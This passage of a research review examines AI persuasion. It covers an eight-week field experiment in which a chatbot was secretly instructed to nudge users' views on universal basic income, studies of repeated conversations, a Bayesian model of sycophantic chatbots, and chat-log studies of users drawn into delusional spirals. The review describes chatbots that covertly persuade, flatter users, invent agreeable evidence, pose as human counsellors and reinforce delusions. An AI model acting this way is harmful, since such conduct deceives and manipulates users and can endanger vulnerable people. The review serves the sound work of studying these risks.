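*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* reports the most direct test of build-up, a field experiment in which people used a chatbot largely for their own purposes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a platform much like ChatGPT and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants could import their preferences from the chatbot they already used and choose between two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5.

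The first four weeks let people get used to the platform. The researchers paid them to complete tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim, and average trust in the platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. Then the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks:

| Group | People | Chatbot during the eight weeks | Chat in the final survey |
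|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | 1,422 | Told to argue discreetly against the person's view of universal basic income | Impressions of autumn |
| Control | 1,106 | Unmodified | Impressions of autumn |
| Single conversation | 632 | Unmodified | Openly argued against the person's view of universal basic income |

Under a universal basic income, the government pays everyone a regular sum with no conditions. The researchers chose this topic because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it relates to everyday subjects such as jobs and money. In the stealth group, the chatbot argued against basic income with people who supported it and for it with people who opposed it. Its instructions allowed one or two sentences of argument, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally. Participants in all groups earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations,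 on any subject.

At the end, 2,566 of the 3,160 people answered three questions about basic income. People in the stealth group moved 0.034 SD in the chatbot's direction compared with people who used the unmodified chatbot, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The 95% interval is zero to 0.069, so the effect is barely distinguishable from chance. The single open conversation moved people 0.36 SD, or about half a point.

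One question was about a payment of $1,500 a month. If people had voted according to their answers, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points in the chatbot's direction. The eight weeks of discreet argument would have shifted it by 1 point, which could easily be chance (interval −1.6 to 3.7).

Some people noticed the discreet arguments. People in the stealth group were slightly more likely than the control group to feel that the platform was biased (by 0.12 SD) or trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they sent about as many messages as the control group during the eight weeks.

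### Few openings or weak influence?

The 0.034 SD figure is an intention-to-treat effect, so it includes people whose conversations never mentioned basic income. The chatbot brought up the subject in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, and after five weeks two-thirds of the group had not encountered it. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to the platform for all three groups. By the end, basic income had come up in at least one conversation for 60% of the stealth group.

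If the arguments had no effect on the other 40%, the effect on those who encountered them follows from simple division:

average effect = share exposed × effect per exposed person

effect per exposed person = 0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 SD

Velez and colleagues made a similar adjustment with a stricter definition of exposure. The chatbot's arguments against basic income often acknowledged its benefits first, so a mention didn't always amount to an argument for the assigned side. They therefore counted people as exposed only if the chatbot had clearly argued that side to them. Being in the stealth group raised the share of people exposed by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068 SD per exposed person (interval 0 to 0.136). This estimate would be too high if the more hesitant mentions also shifted some people's views.

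By either calculation, a lack of openings explains only a small part of the gap between the two treatments. If everyone exposed had moved as far as people did in the open conversation, the average effect across the whole stealth group would have been 0.60 × 0.36, or about 0.22 SD. The actual effect was less than a sixth of that.

The arguments therefore had little influence even on people who encountered them, but those people were exposed to little argument. People with whom the chatbot argued its side averaged about 2.7 such conversations in eight weeks. In the typical stealth conversation that mentioned basic income, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Basic income was also the subject of the open conversation, so people could object and the chatbot could answer. In a stealth conversation, someone might have asked for help with a household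 budget and found a sentence about basic income at the end of the reply.

The experiment is good evidence that brief mentions of basic income have little effect, but it did not test sustained argument over several weeks, because no group had a full conversation about the topic every week.

How the chatbot delivered its arguments may have mattered more than how stubborn people were. It raised basic income more often when arguing for the policy (3.0 conversations per person) than when arguing against it (1.8). The estimated stealth effect was larger among opponents of the policy (0.057 SD) than among supporters (0.022 SD), while in the open conversation supporters moved further than opponents (0.42 SD compared with 0.22 SD). The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons, and the two stealth estimates are too imprecise to show a real difference between the groups.

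A side experiment on the same platform gave the chatbot more opportunity to argue. Before the eight weeks began, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with it. The chatbot had hidden instructions to argue to some participants that social media benefits mental health, and instructions to present both sides to the rest. People in the first group ended up 0.168 SD more favourable to social media, about five times the effect of the eight-week treatment.

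| Comparison | Effect (SD) | When people answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth group, everyone assigned | 0.034 | End of the eight weeks |
| Stealth group, per person who saw any mention | 0.057 | End of the eight weeks |
| Stealth group, per person who heard the assigned side argued | 0.068 | End of the eight weeks |
| Social media, hidden aim against balanced chatbot | 0.168 | While the instructions were active |
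| One open conversation about basic income | 0.36 | Right after the conversation |

A chatbot with a hidden aim can evidently shift people's opinions on this platform when they are discussing the subject and the chatbot can argue at length. But the side experiment changed both conditions at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Opinions about social media may also be easier or harder to shift than opinions about basic income.

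### Did the influence build up?

During the eight weeks, participants also answered one question about basic income in each of seven weekly surveys. The difference between the stealth group and everyone else ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, with no clear upward trend, and was statistically indistinguishable from zero every week.

These results rule out a large build-up but not a small one. Only a third of the stealth group had encountered the subject after five weeks, so an effect of 0.057 SD per exposed person would have averaged about 0.019 SD across the group. The weekly estimates had standard errors between 0.017 and 0.020, so the surveys could not have reliably detected an effect that small.

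Velez and colleagues also tested whether people who had more of these conversations moved further. Since the number of conversations partly depended on what people chose to talk about, the researchers used the stealth instructions to replay each person's conversations from the first four weeks and measured how often the chatbot would have raised basic income. The third of the stealth group with the highest predicted rates went on to average 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the lowest third. The effect was no larger among people with higher predicted rates.

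This test also has little statistical power. Members of the stealth group averaged about 1.2 persuasive conversations each, so the effect is roughly 0.028 SD per conversation. If every conversation added that much, an extra 1.1 conversations would add about 0.03 SD. An experiment of this size can't reliably detect such a small difference between one third of its participants and another.

Some evidence suggests that the effect existed but faded quickly. About a quarter of participants had a conversation that offered an opening for basic income within 24 hours of the final survey. Among them, the effect was 0.099 SD, about three times the overall figure. Among everyone with an opening in the last seven days, it was 0.059 SD. People chose what to talk about, so those with a recent opening may already have differed from the others. But fading would explain why the weekly surveys show no build-up.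 With fewer than three persuasive conversations in eight weeks, most of the effect of one could have disappeared before the next.

The side experiment on social media followed people for longer. Three weeks after the first measurement, the effect had fallen from 0.168 to 0.101 SD. It stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 SD from the fifth week to the eighth. By the ninth week it was about 0.03 SD and no longer distinguishable from zero. The effect on one belief was more persistent. After eight weeks, people who had talked with the one-sided chatbot were still about 0.1 SD less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful.

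Fading may also exaggerate the gap between 0.034 and 0.36 SD. People answered the questions right after the open conversation, while many in the stealth group had last heard an argument days or weeks earlier. If 40% of the open conversation's effect remained after a month, as in the Levers study, it would be about 0.14 SD, or four times the stealth effect instead of ten. A survey planned for four weeks later would have measured this, but Velez and colleagues cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small.

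### Four weekly debates with the same chatbot

Weekly conversations about one subject would come closer to testing sustained argument. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of such conversations. In spring 2025, 770 Italian adults each had four ten-turn sessions, one week apart. In every session, each person discussed the same topic (climate change, anxiety about mathematics, or health misinformation) with the same model (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 or Mistral Large).

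The researchers encouraged both sides to argue. Participants had to write at least 50 words in their first message, and the screen showed them ways to challenge the chatbot, such as asking how certain it was. The researchers told the chatbot to point out fallacies in the person's opening argument, keep its replies to about 100 words, and never let the person change the subject.

After each session, people rated from 1 to 100 how convinced they were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. They also said how human the chatbot had seemed and how much of an imaginary €100 they would keep rather than give to a relevant charity. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers and found that people's convictions tended to persist from week to week ("longitudinal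 inertia in convictions").

We can't learn much from this pattern about how far the conversations moved people. Participants first rated their conviction after the first session. If that session had made someone much less sure of his arguments and the other three had changed nothing, his ratings would be as stable as those of someone who never moved. Everyone also talked with a chatbot, so we can't compare them with people who went the four weeks without one.

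A participant who reports a large change of opinion after a session may have moved toward the chatbot's arguments or away from them, so the rating can't be turned into a persuasion delta. Ratings of opinion change can also seem to conflict with ratings of conviction. One example participant in *Talk2AI* reported being 100% convinced of the initial arguments but rated the change in opinion at 50. That person may have kept the same conclusion while learning something new about the topic, or may have read the questions differently from how the researchers meant them.

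The 770 participants are also an unusual group. More than 2,600 people registered, but the dataset includes only those who completed every session and questionnaire and passed the quality checks. People who found the debates tiresome or unsettling may have left before the end.

### Growing readier to take advice

Repeated conversations might change people's opinion of the chatbot before they change their opinion of the subject. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, 992 people talked with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days about personal relationships, including how to set boundaries and how to repair a strained relationship. One group's chatbot had no information about them, another's had summaries of their earlier sessions, and a third's had a profile based on a long questionnaire.

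Most of the changes over the five days were similar in all three groups. With each session, people's ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness rose by about 0.14 points, their feeling of closeness to it by 0.15, and their willingness to accept and act on its advice by about 0.08. Closeness therefore rose by about 0.6 points from the first day to the fifth, compared with an overall average of about 4.2.

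Personal information mostly made no difference, but after the first session people were less willing to take advice from either personalised chatbot than from the ordinary one. One of the personalised chatbots had no earlier sessions to draw on yet, so its instructions to personalise its replies may have been enough to cause this. The gap narrowed over the following days for the group whose chatbot used the questionnaire.

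Akbulut and colleagues attribute the shared changes to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but the study had no comparison group that went the five days without a chatbot. The topic changed every day, so some of the rise might reflect the order of the topics. People might also have given higher ratings as they got used to the questionnaire. The analysis leaves out the people who stopped partway, about 10% of those who completed the first session, and they may have liked the chatbot less.

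The study didn't measure whether anyone's judgments about their relationships changed. But if a woman becomes readier to take a chatbot's advice, the same reply could change her judgment more on the fifth day than on the first. The basic income experiment offers only weak evidence for this. The stealth effect was 0.060 SD among people who had trusted the platform beforehand and 0.021 SD among those who hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38).

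People may also turn less to other advisers, who could correct a chatbot's mistakes. After the five days, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert, even after the researchers adjusted for how comfortable they had been at the start. Participants had become less comfortable asking other people in two of the three groups, but not in the group whose chatbot used the questionnaire. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot with a file of personal data seems more like a machine, so it is a less natural substitute for a friend.

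### Better answers without better judgment

Repeated conversations could also teach people something that lasts. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, studied whether talking with an AI about the news makes people better at recognising fake news by themselves. They tested 67 people at the start of a month, after two weeks and after four weeks. Each time, participants followed the same steps:

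1. They judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake.
2. They discussed the same items with GPT-4o, which tried to persuade them of the right answer, and then judged them again.
3. They judged new items without help.

The conversations raised people's accuracy on the discussed items by an average of 21 percentage points. When their first judgment was wrong, they changed it 81% of the time. But their accuracy on the new items in the third step was 15.3 percentage points lower after four weeks than at the start. Almost all of this decline was on fake items.

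The researchers warn that AI may damage people's ability to detect misinformation in the long run, but their data don't establish this. If people had lost a skill, they should also have done worse in the first step, before they talked with the AI that day. Accuracy there fell by 6.8 points, but the interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so the fall could reflect either a real loss of skill or chance.

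A temporary effect of using the AI would fit the results better. People may have been tired by the third step of a 40-minute session, or they may have grown used to having help and put in less effort once it was gone. The news items also differed from one test to the next, so the last ones may have been harder. The study had no comparison group that practised without AI, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

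The setup may also have encouraged people to rely on the AI. Rani and colleagues had removed the items it misclassified beforehand, so accepting its answers was nearly always right. People in that situation have little reason to learn to check for themselves.

The way the AI taught may also matter. In an exploratory analysis, people did better on fake items in the first step when the AI tended to ask them guiding questions (correlation 0.46) and worse when it tended to give away the answer at the start (−0.31). The questions may have helped people learn, or the AI may have asked more questions of people who were already doing well. The analysis covered 21 conversational techniques, so some correlations could also be due to chance.

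In this study, the apparent effect of repeated conversations depended on which items researchers measured. People's beliefs about the items they discussed moved toward the truth in every session, but the new items gave no sign that people had become better at finding it.

### What repetition might add

Someone who uses the same chatbot for months may meet the same claim many times. Psychologists have found that people tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. As Rani and colleagues explain, repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people seem to take that ease as a sign of accuracy. Knowing a subject well doesn't reliably protect people from the effect.

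Suppose a man reads in a conversation with a chatbot that a certain vitamin prevents colds. He doubts it and forgets about it. A month later the chatbot repeats the claim in a recipe, and it sounds familiar. He may now find it more believable, although he has no new evidence and doesn't remember where he first read it.

None of these experiments isolates that effect in conversations with a chatbot. Velez and colleagues' chatbot returned to the same policy but adapted its argument to each conversation, and most people met it only a few times. The study also measured support for a policy, while the illusory truth effect concerns whether a statement seems true. Someone could come to believe that basic income reduces poverty and still oppose it because of the cost. In Talk2AI, people returned to the same topic every week, but the chatbot didn't have to repeat any particular claim. Moore and colleagues'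 persuader did repeat one sentence, but it was tested only on simulated listeners.

A cleaner test would have a chatbot mention the same false claim in one, three or six sessions over several weeks. Some days later, people would rate how true the claim seemed, along with similar claims they had never seen. Some groups would receive a new reason each time and others only the bare claim, because repeated arguments can also persuade by adding information. The test could also vary whether the user or the chatbot makes the claim first, since a sycophantic chatbot may repeat a user's own idea back to her, and this might make the idea seem truer as well.

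### Does laboratory persuasion carry over to ordinary use?

The small effect in the field experiment is relevant to a dispute about how to interpret the much larger effects found in the laboratory. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the laboratory effects don't carry over to real life. People in an experiment have agreed to take part, so the AI already has their attention and can write them long, detailed messages, an opportunity most people never give it outside the laboratory.

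His main evidence comes from the 2026 US midterm elections. One campaign that used a chatbot to text voters reported that only 1.7% replied. Of those, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is about two or three in every thousand people contacted. Campaigns also spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it Republican money, yet the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

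The response rate is good evidence that attention is scarce, but the election result is much weaker evidence. AI was used to make an advertisement, not to talk with voters, and the Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisement. The result also differed from the polls by four percentage points, so a one-point effect, like the one estimated for the stealth chatbot, would be impossible to detect.

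Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view the person already holds is harder still. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaign methods, including the cost of reaching people. The saving is modest, even though a language model can produce arguments almost for free, because a campaign still has to pay to get people's attention.

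Figures on ordinary use support this, though they depend on how broadly one defines politics. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, while 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Someone who has ten typical conversations a week would discuss an election roughly once every 20 weeks and a political or social issue roughly once every two weeks.

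A company could try to create more opportunities for persuasion by making its chatbot raise politics more often or argue harder, but people would be more likely to notice. In the field experiment, the open conversation increased people's sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade them by 1.55 SD, compared with 0.13 SD for the stealth chatbot.

Velez and colleagues point out that an effect as small as the one they found could still matter in a close election. A company that changed the instructions of a popular chatbot would reach millions of people at once, which no canvassing campaign could do.

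Another reply is that experiments may understate what models can do, since researchers have to follow ethical rules that a real manipulator would ignore. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) compares two tests of GPT-4o's persuasiveness, both using the kind of arguments people post on ChangeMyView. In OpenAI's test, contractors' ratings placed the model's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. When researchers in Zurich secretly let the model post on the forum, its accounts changed people's minds more often than about 98% of users did. Some of the accounts posed as people with relevant experience, such as a trauma counsellor. The tests measured different things, so the gap may not be due to deception. People also post on ChangeMyView because they want to hear opposing arguments, so the forum result is weak evidence of how an AI would get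 the attention of someone who doesn't.

Linch still gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world than to the experiments, and thinks current AI is more persuasive in real-world settings than an average person but less so than an average professional persuader. Linch and Tadepalli disagree more about future AI. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) expects that AI could soon surpass the best human persuaders, and counts sustained relationships and deception as forms of persuasion alongside argument. If that is right, the lack of visible effects so far would be poor evidence about future effects.

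People have reportedly already used AI to influence others outside experiments. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, lists several cases in *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). For example, state-linked groups have used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers in Western companies, and extremist groups have used it to expand their recruitment. The institute adds that we can't tell from such cases how effective AI influence is.

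The argument about attention is strongest when someone else chooses the topic. A campaign wants to talk about its candidate, and the stealth chatbot could mention basic income only when an opening came up. But a person who asks a chatbot every evening whether to leave her husband has chosen the topic herself and gives it her full attention, and each session can pick up where the last one ended. We can't infer from the field experiment or the election results how far her judgment might drift. An average over 2,566 people could also hide large changes in a few heavy users, such as those whose beliefs escalate over hundreds of messages.

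## A mathematical model of how an agreeable chatbot misleads a rational user

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) argues that people whose beliefs escalate over long chats need not be careless or gullible. In its simulations, a user who reasons flawlessly from what a chatbot tells her can still become almost certain of something false. One of the real cases behind the paper is that of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness. Within weeks of starting to use a chatbot for office tasks, he believed that he was trapped in a false universe.

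### Weighing evidence with odds

Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 50% means odds of 1 and 75% means odds of 3. New evidence changes the odds like this:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false)

Suppose a woman wonders whether a herbal tablet helps people sleep. It doesn't, but she thinks both possibilities are equally likely, so her odds that it works are 1, or 50%. Each study of the tablet has a 60% chance of reaching the right conclusion. A study that finds a benefit is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the tablet works (60%) as if it doesn't (40%). After she reads one such study, her odds are 1.5, or 60%. After a second, they are 2.25, or 69%. A study that finds no benefit divides her odds by 1.5.

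She should multiply her odds again only if the second study is new evidence. If two friends tell her about the same study, her odds should stay at 1.5.

### What happens in each turn

The model by Chandra and colleagues has two hypotheses, one true and one false. Every turn has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% confident that the tablet works, she says so 70% of the time and says the opposite otherwise.
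2. The chatbot looks up two new facts, such as the results of two studies. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. With probability π, the chatbot chooses its reply to agree with her. It reports whichever result would most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, and makes one up if neither study fits. Otherwise it picks one of the two results at random and reports it accurately.
4. The user updates her odds with Bayes' rule.

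The sycophancy rate π ranges from 0, where the chatbot is impartial, to 1, where it always agrees with the user. The chatbot never tries to lead her to a particular conclusion, so any direction the conversation takes comes from her own statements.

### Four turns with an agreeable chatbot

Step 4 depends on what the user believes about the chatbot. The unsuspecting user assumes that every reply is impartial. In the table, the same four replies leave the user more or less confident that the tablet works, depending on what she assumes.

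| Turn | Her opinion | Study in the reply | If she assumes all replies are impartial | If she knows that π is 0.5 | If she knows that π is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | It works | Found a benefit | 60% | 53% | 50% |
| 2 | It works | Found a benefit | 69% | 57% | 50% |
| 3 | It doesn't | Found no benefit | 60% | 53% | 50% |
| 4 | It works | Found a benefit | 69% | 57% | 50% |

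If the chatbot always agrees, its reply at turn 1 just repeats the user's opinion and would be the same whether or not the tablet worked, so her odds should stay at 1. The unsuspecting user multiplies them by 1.5 because she mistakes the reply for an independent study.

At 69% confidence, she is more likely to say that the tablet works than she was at 50%, so more of the replies support that claim and her mistaken confidence rises further. If she had happened to voice doubt in the first two turns, the same process would have moved her toward the truth.

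Batista and Griffiths prove a similar result for a chatbot that picks examples to fit the user's hypothesis. Each user becomes more confident, but the average belief in each hypothesis across many users does not change, because the examples contain no information about the world.

### How often the user ends up certain and wrong

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 turns for each of 11 values of π. The user always started with 50% confidence in the false hypothesis. The researchers counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if her confidence ever reached 99%.

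This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, though an unlucky run of misleading facts could cause it. It was significantly more common even at a π of 0.1, and at a π of 1 it happened in half of conversations. Konigsberg reran the model with 50 turns in *The Sycophancy Externality* (2026) and got rates of 44.5% at a π of 0.8 and 50.6% at 1, counting only users who were still at 99% when the conversation ended.

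The model's rules also imply the rates in between. With facts of this strength, the user reaches 99% once she has heard 12 more replies for the falsehood than against it, and the chance of that ever happening in an endless conversation is a matter of arithmetic:

| Sycophancy rate π | Chance that an unsuspecting user ever becomes 99% sure of the falsehood |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 3% |
| 0.2 | 9% |
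| 0.5 | 31% |
| 0.8 | 44% |
| 1 | 50% |

Part of this risk comes from the invented facts, not from agreement. To separate the two, Chandra and colleagues simulated a chatbot that makes up random claims instead of agreeable ones. It also misled some users, but fewer than the agreeable chatbot did at every value of π above 0. When it invented every claim, about 23% of users became certain of the falsehood within 100 turns, because a long series of random claims sometimes heavily favors one side. Agreement roughly doubles that figure because each reply then reinforces the view the user already leans toward.

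It is unclear which row of the table describes real chatbots. Chandra and colleagues suggest a π of 0.5 to 0.7, based on tests by Fanous and colleagues. But Batista and Griffiths report that models in those tests behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases and changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%. An agreeable reply in the simulation ignores the truth, so the lower figure may be the better estimate of π.

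### A chatbot that tells only the truth

One possible remedy is to stop the chatbot from making things up. Chandra and colleagues simulated a factual chatbot that reports only real results but still favors those that please the user. Spirals became rarer but remained significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot, even at a π of 0.1.

When the user says that the tablet works, an impartial reply supports her 40% of the time. A factual but agreeable chatbot can support her whenever at least one of its two studies found a benefit, which happens 64% of the time. Every study it mentions is real, but she cannot know about the ones it left out. When π is 1, about 15% of unsuspecting users would eventually become certain of the falsehood, compared with 50% when the chatbot can invent results.

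That improvement depends heavily on the chatbot having only two facts to choose from, a number the researchers picked for convenience. With five facts, at least one supports the false view 92% of the time, and the share of users misled rises to about 40%. With ten, the share is almost as high as with a chatbot that lies. On most subjects people argue about, a chatbot can draw on far more than ten true facts, so the model gives less reason to rely on factual accuracy than the two-fact simulation suggests.

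### A user who expects flattery

The other remedy is to warn people. Chandra and colleagues simulated an informed user, who knows how the chatbot chooses its replies but not how often it chooses them to agree with her (π). She starts by thinking that every value of π from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After each reply, she revises both her belief about the tablet and her estimate of π.

Informed users spiralled far less often than unsuspecting ones. According to the trade news site PPC Land, the scale on the researchers' graphs stops at 1.5% for informed users and at 60% for unsuspecting users. But informed users still spiralled significantly more often at a π of 0.1 to 0.5 than with an impartial chatbot. The rate declined from 0.6 upwards because constant agreement is easy to notice. At those levels, informed users discounted nearly everything the chatbot told them and stayed close to 50%, so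 they avoided the falsehood but did not learn the truth.

An informed user gives less weight to agreement but full weight to disagreement, since only an impartial reply would contradict her. If she thinks π is 0.5, a reply that agrees with her changes her odds by a factor of only 1.14, while one that contradicts her still changes them by the full factor of 1.5.

The remaining risk arises because she has to judge the chatbot by the same replies that she uses to judge the tablet. Suppose she keeps stating that the tablet works, and 70% of the replies agree. She should expect that rate if the tablet works and π is 0.25, but also if the tablet doesn't work and π is 0.5. She could tell the two cases apart by arguing the opposite, because the chatbot would then agree 55% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second. But in the model she argues the opposite less and less often as she becomes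 surer that the tablet works, which is when she most needs this test.

In *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) recommend a test of this kind. The user opens several separate conversations while still undecided, leans slightly one way in some and the other way in others, and checks whether the chatbot offers conflicting evidence.

Among informed users, the factual chatbot caused more spirals than the one that could lie, so combining the two remedies worked less well than informing users alone. The rate of spirals also kept rising with π. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truths are harder to detect than lies. When a chatbot that can lie tries to agree with a false opinion, it always succeeds, while the factual one succeeds 64% of the time, so its responses look more like honest evidence.

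Konigsberg makes a different objection to awareness. In his simulation, under 0.2% of informed users became deluded, but each user then talked with a friend for ten turns. At a π of 0.8, the informed users' friends had an average confidence in the truth 9.4 percentage points lower than if the chatbot had been impartial, almost the same as the 9.8-point drop for unsuspecting users' friends. Konigsberg describes this as hidden bias that spreads from person to person. But his measure doesn't separate friends who learned something false from friends who learned nothing. An informed user who is still only 50% confident in the truth has little to pass on, so most of the 9.4 points may reflect missing knowledge rather than bias.

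### Are these users really rational?

The high rates are for the unsuspecting user, who fits the title's description of an ideal Bayesian only in a narrow sense. She calculates correctly from the assumption that the chatbot is impartial, but she can never give up that assumption, even after a hundred replies that follow her every change of mind. A reasoner with even a little doubt would eventually notice the pattern.

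The informed user fits the title better, and her risk of being misled has a strict limit. To move from even odds to 99 to 1 in favour of the falsehood, she must receive a series of replies at least 99 times as likely if the falsehood is true as if it isn't. Averaged over the values of π she considered equally likely, this can happen in at most 1 conversation in 99, however long the conversations are. Her risk can exceed that at some sycophancy rates only if it is lower at others.

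In the model, people who trust a chatbot completely can spiral often without making any error in reasoning, and even those who understand the chatbot can spiral, though rarely. Chandra and colleagues point out that rare events matter when a billion people use chatbots, since 0.1% of them is a million people.

People who respond less to each reply may resist better than the ideal user, so Chandra and colleagues aren't justified in treating the ideal user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people's ratings moved only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. Someone who updated that slowly would need about twice as many agreeable replies to become certain. But real people may also like being flattered. Torres came to suspect that his chatbot was sycophantic and kept spiralling anyway, and Chandra and colleagues cite studies in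 which some users noticed the flattery and welcomed it.

### Starting beliefs, outside evidence and length

The 50% figure depends on the user starting with no opinion. When π is 1, a user who starts out 40% confident in the falsehood has about a 26% chance of becoming certain of it. That chance falls to about 10% if she starts at 31%, and to below 0.1% if she starts at 12%. Few people would start out anywhere near 50% confident that they live in a false universe. The model is therefore better at explaining how someone who is already half convinced becomes certain than how anyone comes to take such an idea seriously. A person might come to take an unlikely idea seriously by raising it repeatedly out of curiosity, but the simulated user states opinions only in proportion to her belief in them.

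The simulated user also learns only from the chatbot. An agreeable reply moves her one step toward her stated opinion. An independent fact from another source would move her one step toward the truth 60% of the time and one step away 40% of the time, which averages a fifth of a step toward the truth. She would therefore need five outside facts, on average, to offset each agreeable reply. Someone who talks to friends, reads widely and uses a chatbot occasionally might easily come across that many, while someone who spends all day with the chatbot might not.

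Ghosh and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with an equation for how the log-odds of the false belief, H, change over time. In the simplest case it is:

rate of change of H = aH − 2r sinh(H)

The first term is the feedback, where a is the chatbot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's fondness for flattery. The second is the user's own tendency to return to an undecided view (sinh grows ever faster as H moves away from zero). A small leaning fades if a is less than 2r, but if a is greater, the leaning grows until the user settles into a firm belief on one side or the other. Strong enough outside evidence can still dislodge that belief. The equation can't test whether warnings work, because the model assumes that an informed user's fondness for flattery is about zero, which breaks the loop by assumption.

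The effect of conversation length depends on π. Once the user is nearly certain of the falsehood, an agreeable reply always supports it, but 60% of impartial replies contradict it. If π is below one-sixth, most replies will contradict her, and a long enough conversation will correct her. If π is above one-sixth, each further turn tends to make her more certain. Chandra and colleagues' measure doesn't show this difference because it counts everyone who ever reaches 99% certainty, including those who later recover, so it cannot fall as conversations get longer.

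A turn in the model also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of real conversation. A user who starts at 50% needs at least 12 agreeable replies to reach 99%, so nobody can get there in ten turns. But if each study had an 80% chance of being right, four replies would be enough. We therefore can't use the simulation to estimate how many turns it takes for a real chat to become risky.

### What data could contradict

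If most people resembled the unsuspecting user, chats with a fairly sycophantic chatbot should push people with opposite leanings further apart. When Conlon and Schwardmann described their experiment to 249 researchers, 82.3% expected this, but the ordinary chatbot brought people closer together. A version that was about twice as sycophantic weakened this effect but didn't reverse it. The chats lasted only about three minutes, so they provide little evidence about what happens over 100 turns. But when π is 0.5 or more, the model predicts some widening within the first few turns, and none occurred.

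People may already discount the flattery they expect, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest. Those who used AI at least weekly converged more than others, which is consistent with this, although frequent users may differ in other ways.

Evidence better supports the prediction that selected examples can mislead people even when every example is accurate. Batista and Griffiths tested it with 557 people who had to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and said how confident they were. After each of the first two rounds, a chatbot gave them another sequence.

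With an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, 5.9% of participants found the rule, and confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100. With randomly chosen even numbers, 29.5% found it, and confidence fell by 56.8 points. When the chatbot was told to flatter people but not which sequences to show, 11.8% found the rule, no worse than with the ordinary chatbot. This suggests that the choice of examples mattered more than the tone. About 16% of the random-number group gave no final confidence rating, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. The task was also a five-minute number puzzle, which is very different from a belief about one's own life.

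A more direct test would randomly assign undecided people to argue for or against the same claim at the start of a long conversation. With an agreeable chatbot, the two groups should move steadily apart, and most people should end up near one extreme or the other. With a chatbot that chose its facts without seeing their opinions, the groups should come together. If people became just as extreme with that chatbot, the agreeable chatbot's tendency to agree would not be the cause.

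The model could also misrepresent the chatbot, because the simulated chatbot's replies depend only on the user's latest statement. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) found that in real transcripts, the chatbot's influence on its own later messages did the most to sustain delusional beliefs.

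## What 390,000 messages show about beliefs that escalate

The finding about the chatbot's influence on itself comes from chat logs that 19 people gave to researchers. Many of them belonged to a support group for people who felt chatbots had harmed them, and journalists referred others to the researchers. *The Dynamics of Delusion* uses 390,447 messages from these logs to estimate how strongly the person and the chatbot each influenced what came next.

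*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the same set of messages. One participant discussed physics with a chatbot, received a mistaken explanation, and came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future. Another began by writing a screenplay and fell in love with a character the chatbot played. One died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot. About half the logs included pseudoscientific theories, and about half included discussions of whether the AI was conscious.

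The logs vary widely in size. One person supplied 121,415 messages, almost a third of the total, while five people each supplied only one conversation. The median conversation had 14 messages, and the longest had 5,067. Where the researchers could identify the chatbot, it was usually GPT-4o.

### Labelling the messages

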